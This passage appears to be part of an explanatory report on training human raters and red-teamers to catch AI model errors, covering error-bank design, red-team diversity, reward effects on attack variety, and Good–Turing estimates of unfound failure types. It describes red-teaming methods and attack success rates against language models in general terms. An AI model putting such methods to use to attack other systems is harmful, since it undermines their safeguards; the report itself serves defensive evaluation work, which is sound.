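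Knowing what correct outputs look like also helps. Muhl-Richardson and colleagues had 60 people sort 196 X-ray images of single objects into categories. A third of the people saw only dangerous objects, a third saw only safe ones, and a third saw an equal number of both. Everyone then judged 168 bags, half of which contained a dangerous object that nobody had seen before.

| Objects in training | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) |
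|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous only | 74% | 38% | 1.00 |
| Safe only | 62% | 15% | 1.46 |
| Half of each | 70% | 19% | 1.45 |

People who had studied only safe objects were better at telling dangerous bags from safe ones than people who had studied only dangerous objects. They had never practised on threats, so spotting one by noticing that something didn't belong is a form of transfer. But they were more reluctant to flag bags and missed more threats. The group that studied both kinds of object told the bags apart nearly as well as the safe-only group, without missing many more threats than the threat-only group, so its training is the best model for raters.

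The method has limits. In a later experiment, people trained on safe objects caught 67% of the threats in ordinary bags but only about 40% when the objects overlapped more. Correct AI answers also vary more than the contents of a suitcase, and a false sentence can look just like a true one. Knowing what is normal will help most with errors that leave something out of place, such as a court ruling with the wrong kind of case number.

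### When narrow training is enough

How much transfer matters depends on what share of the model's errors the taught patterns cover. Some managers may argue that it hardly matters, because models repeat the same mistakes and people who reliably catch the known ones already prevent a lot of harm.

In the school maths problems that Stringham and colleagues analysed, the patterns worth teaching covered 38% of one model's errors and 11% of a better model's. If a course raises the share of those errors that people catch by 30 percentage points and changes nothing else, the overall catch rate rises by about 11 points for the first model and 3 for the second. That gain would disappear if the catch rate on all other errors fell by about 18 points for the first model, or by less than 4 for the second. Narrow training is therefore riskier with better models, at least if their remaining errors are as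 scattered as this example suggests.

Stringham and colleagues warn that a pattern with very high coverage may be too broad to act on. On a set of exam questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's error rate passed the cutoff in all five maths subjects, so together those subjects covered 100% of its maths errors. "Be careful with maths" would be accurate advice, but it wouldn't help anyone find the mistakes.

Training people to catch one known type of error may be worthwhile if that error could kill a patient or delete a customer's data, even if it makes up only 2% of errors and the skill never carries over to other types. The company should still check that hit rates on other serious errors haven't fallen.

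Known errors with clear signs are also the easiest for software to catch. A program can look up every citation in an answer, and a company that can automate a check like this shouldn't spend weeks teaching people to do it. Narrow training makes the most sense for recurring errors that take human judgement to catch, in a model the company expects to keep using for some time.

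## Training red-teamers and renewing the error bank

Narrow training suits red-teamers least of all because their job is to find new kinds of failure. Raters still prevent some harm when they catch a familiar error, such as an invented citation, but provoking that error again gives developers no new information. Drilling red-teamers on known kinds of failure may therefore make them better at the wrong task.

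Rewarding success alone can have the same effect. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained one language model to attack another, rewarding it only when an attack worked. In three runs, its success rate rose by 58 to 81 percentage points, but its attacks on any one topic became 37% to 39% less varied. *CART* (2026) notes that an early success can also lead an automated search towards similar strategies.

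Pay can push people in the same direction as these programs, even though people learn differently. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic asked 324 crowdworkers to make chatbots misbehave and paid most of them per set of five conversations. Some workers reused one sentence with a word or two changed, which let them finish more sets.

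### How much red-teamers differ

About 15% of Ganguli's workers made roughly 80% of the 38,961 red-teaming attempts. Workers could choose how much to do, so this mainly shows a difference in effort. But the researchers also estimated how effective each worker was, and found that some were particularly good at red-teaming and others were not.

Contests show a similar spread. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) describes one with 11 AI red-teaming tasks. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 solved at least one task, and about a third of those 217 solved them all. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that 85% of participants with expertise in neither AI nor security contests completed at most one challenge, while 91% of those who knew AI but not security contests completed several. However, contest organisers already know what there is to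 find, so these results may not show who would discover something new.

It is much less clear whether instruction helps. No published trial seems to have randomly assigned people to a red-teaming course and then counted the new failures they found. The closest experiment used AI attackers. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, rewrote the instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions and made 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The rate was 15.1% when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they didn't.

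None of the five originals came both with and without examples, so other differences between them could explain the gap. The analysis also compared only success, not variety. Examples might help beginners get started but narrow what they try, so a course could show a few from very different areas and then remove them.

Since nobody knows how many failures a real model has, trainers could build a practice system with, say, 20 known faults spread over ten areas. If a trainee finds eight faults, all in the same three areas, the program can send them to the other seven areas. This would adapt red-team training to each person's misses, though nobody appears to have tried it.

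### Spreading the search

An organisation can also widen the search by varying the assignments it gives. In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a program wrote the instructions for 225 red-teamers. Each assignment combined up to five elements: the rule the model should break, how hard to push, the kind of use to imitate, a topic of the person's choice and, for hate speech and stereotypes, the group to target. The attempts covered the groups fairly evenly, except where the researchers couldn't recruit enough people.

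Weidinger and colleagues then compared samples of these conversations with samples from two earlier exercises that gave people much more freedom, and with conversations that ordinary users had flagged as bad. A program sorted all the conversations into 20 themes. The table shows the share of each sample that fell under four of these themes.

| Theme | Flagged by users | Anthropic, 2022 | DEF CON hacker conference | *STAR* |
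|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Image analysis and software | 13% | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Gender and race bias | 2% | 4% | 1% | 25% |
| Help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 21% | 1% | 1% |

Open-ended instructions didn't produce broader coverage. Each exercise concentrated on its own area, and all three nearly ignored the one that users complained about most. The comparison is imperfect because someone who gets help with a crime is unlikely to complain, and because the exercises tested different models. But a company can easily make the same comparison for its own product and direct some of its red-teamers to the gaps. Feffer and colleagues conclude that finding few harms in an area may reflect the instructions as well as the model.

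Targeted red-teaming can considerably change the mix of errors in a collection. *StepSafe* (2026) added 512 red-teamed failures to the training data for an AI safety monitor, concentrating on types rarely seen in recordings of agents. The share of reporting faults in the data grew almost eightfold.

Red-teamers also need to know whether a failure they find is new. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) defines several measures that would work for people too, including the number of distinct verified failures per hour and how much each one differs from known examples. A simpler score would give a full point for the first failure of a type, half a point for the second, a third for the third, and so on. Ten failures of one type would earn 2.9 points, and five of different types would earn 5. A simple count would rank the ten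 above the five. Someone other than the finder should decide what counts as a new type, or people will learn to relabel old failures as new ones.

Pairing people with different expertise should also help, because many red-teamers have similar backgrounds. All 22 practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) had studied computer science. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) cites research finding that most company employees who do this work know little about law, history, ethics or linguistics. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop that put 46 people into 12 groups, each with at least one clinical expert. Each group started from a clinician's real working day and looked for plausible questions that produced harmful answers. In about two hours, the groups found 32 such questions.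 When asked to compare two liver patients for a transplant, for example, the model made up a severity score for one of them. A programmer could easily have missed this, but the workshop had no groups without clinicians for comparison.

Expertise may matter more for recognising a failure than for provoking it. In *STAR*, red-teamers who belonged to the targeted group provoked failures about as often as outsiders did. But when judging the conversations, members of the group said the model had broken the hate-speech rule 50% of the time, compared with 41% for outsiders. A company short of specialists could let others do much of the searching for failures and reserve the specialists for checking the results.

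Weidinger and colleagues warn that strict assignments can give people more requirements than they can keep in mind, and may prevent experts from using what they know. They suggest giving experts the assignments as starting points. Red-teaming is also tiring. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), twenty people from stereotyped groups made 82 attempts, 52 of them successful, in 45-minute sessions. They reported high effort and mental demand.

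Software can do much of the repetitive work. OpenAI's automated red-teamer, described in *GPT-Red* (2026), substantially outperformed people on one set of tasks, though its developers caution that this doesn't make it better at everything. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that automation did best at systematic search, while people sometimes did better when a challenge needed creative reasoning. If this holds for newer systems, people should spend their time on unfamiliar areas and leave variations on known failures to the software.

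### Estimating what remains unfound

However well a team searches, it has to decide when to stop. A rule from the 1940s helps with this. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), I. J. Good published it in 1953, after working with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Ecologists use it to estimate how many animals belong to species they haven't seen, and Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applied it to software testing:

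chance that the next find is a new type ≈ types found exactly once ÷ all finds

Suppose a team has found 200 errors, and 18 types have turned up only once. The estimated chance that the next error will be of a new type is 18 ÷ 200, or 9%. This is because any of the 200 errors could equally have been found last, and the last one would have been new only if no other error shared its type, which is true of 18 of them. The estimate is rough. If ten other types turned up twice, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way.

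*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) shows that the rule overestimates on average, which is the safer direction. But in the paper's simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate was at or above the true figure in only 53% of runs, so a team should add a margin to the estimate.

The rule also depends on several assumptions:

- Each find is an independent draw from the same source, and the model doesn't change in the meantime.
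- The source resembles the use the team cares about. Reports from users estimate what users will meet, while finds by red-teamers only estimate what those red-teamers will find next.
- Everyone sorts errors into types in the same way. Finer types leave more of them with a single find, which raises the estimate.
- The people checking can recognise the errors. A type that nobody notices never enters the count.

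Red-teaming breaks the first two, because people choose where to look according to what they have already found.

| What the team does | Finds | Types found once | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects errors from a random sample of use | 200 | 18 | 9% |
| Then produces five more examples of each of those 18 types | 290 | 0 | 0% |
| Or instead finds 30 further types and moves on after one example of each | 230 | 48 | 21% |

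In the second row, the estimate falls to zero even though the team has learned nothing about what is missing. In the third, the estimate more than doubles even though the team has done what a good red-team should. Rewarding novelty therefore makes the estimate unreliable, though it helps the team search. The simplest solution is to keep one collection from directed search and another from a random sample of ordinary use, and to apply the rule only to the random sample.

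If the team knows exactly how its test tasks differ from ordinary use, it can correct for the difference by weighting. Red-teamers who follow their instincts can't supply the numbers needed to do this. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) includes weighting in a method that estimates the chance that the next task reveals a new type of failure. For example, suppose half of 1,000 test tasks are medical, but only 5% of users' requests are. If 20 types of failure turned up once in the medical tasks and 4 turned up once in the others, the unweighted estimate is 24 ÷ 1,000, or 2.4%. The weighted estimate is 5% × 20/500 + 95% × 4/500, or about 1%.

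Li and colleagues' method also lets a team check the result as often as it likes. With an ordinary estimate, someone who checks every day and stops at the first low number will tend to stop when the estimate is low by chance. Li and colleagues tried the method on records of coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 types. It took 3,045 sessions on average to establish, with 95% confidence, that the next session had less than a 10% chance of showing a new type of failure.

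None of these figures reflects severity. The missing 9% might all be trivial slips or might include one that deletes a database, and random testing is poor at ruling out rare disasters. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two possible failure rates, one twice the other. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, then 520 tests without a failure favor the lower rate by a factor of nearly 14. If the higher rate is 1 in 1,000, the factor is only 1.3. A skilled red-teamer can provide more evidence from fewer attempts, but only if they succeed less often against safer models, because otherwise their results can't show which model is safer.

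### The renewal cycle

New finds should go into the error bank regularly. Gray Swan Arena, the contest platform described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), already adds contestants' attacks to public benchmarks continuously, but a bank for training people needs more steps.

1. *Verify each find.* Ganguli's reviewers often disagreed about whether an attempt had succeeded, with agreement of at most 0.55 even on a yes-or-no version of the question, where 1 is perfect. In *STAR*, two people gave a rating and their reasons, and a third decided when they were far apart. The team should also repeat the request several times to see how often the failure occurs.
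2. *Divide the finds.* The builders put some new types into training and hold out others for testing. Every flawed item needs a sound look-alike, much as *StepSafe* paired each failure with a harmless twin.
3. *Retire old errors* that current models no longer make.
4. *Recalibrate difficulty* from overseers' recent answers.
5. *Retrain and retest.* Overseers practise on the new types, then judge fresh outputs from the current model.

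An item should not be retired from the error bank after only a few clean attempts. If a model avoids an error in 20 attempts, its true rate of making that error could still be as high as 14%. By Kaur's calculation, ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 clean attempts. Retired items should be archived, because a later model may make the same error again. Training should keep including very harmful errors even when they have become rare.

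The bank must also record how common each type of error is in ordinary use. Red-teamers deliberately look for unusual errors, so a program that based its practice mix on their finds would prepare raters for a different mix of errors from the one they see in their work.

Retraining should teach raters which old signs of error no longer work, as well as any new ones. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested AI agents on software that had changed since they learned to use it. They succeeded in 23% of tasks, while agents with no experience succeeded in 63%. With complete documentation, the experienced agents still succeeded in only 26% to 49%, and the novices in at least 88%. People may notice changes more readily than these agents did, but a rater who still relies on odd volume numbers to spot fake citations could catch fewer of them than a beginner who looks up every citation.

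### When a bank has gone stale

When Balazadeh and colleagues repeated their workshop's 32 prompts two to four months later, many of the failures didn't recur, sometimes even on the model that had produced them. Some of this may be chance, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. The researchers expect categories of failure, such as made-up facts or fixation on a misleading detail, to last longer than failures on specific prompts. An error bank should therefore be easier to maintain if its lessons are about these categories and its prompts can be replaced.

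New versions also arrive quickly. *GPT-Red* used GPT-5.5 in July 2026, and Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol in November. Developers may change a model between named versions too, so an annual review is not frequent enough. A company could run a short check with every new version and at least every three months, and renew the bank when the results show it is needed.

The table shows what such checks might find for an invented bank that is going stale.

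| | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in a random sample that fit a type in the bank | 80 of 100 | 55 of 100 |
| Errors in the bank that the current model still makes | 70% | 30% |
| Raters' hit rate on items from the bank | 75% | 85% |
| Raters' hit rate on fresh errors | 70% | 58% |

The last two rows are the clearest warning, because a manager who saw only the bank scores would think the raters had improved, when they may have memorised items or heard about them from colleagues. A rise in the Good–Turing estimate from one random sample to the next is another warning, as long as the samples are the same size and the sorting hasn't changed.

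If 5% of outputs contain an error, finding 100 errors through these checks means examining about 2,000 outputs, which takes 100 hours at three minutes each. Rerunning the bank's old prompts takes much less time because software can do most of it. A company might therefore rerun them with every new version and draw a large random sample when many of the old errors have disappeared. It should also draw one occasionally even if they haven't, because a model can keep its old errors and add new ones.
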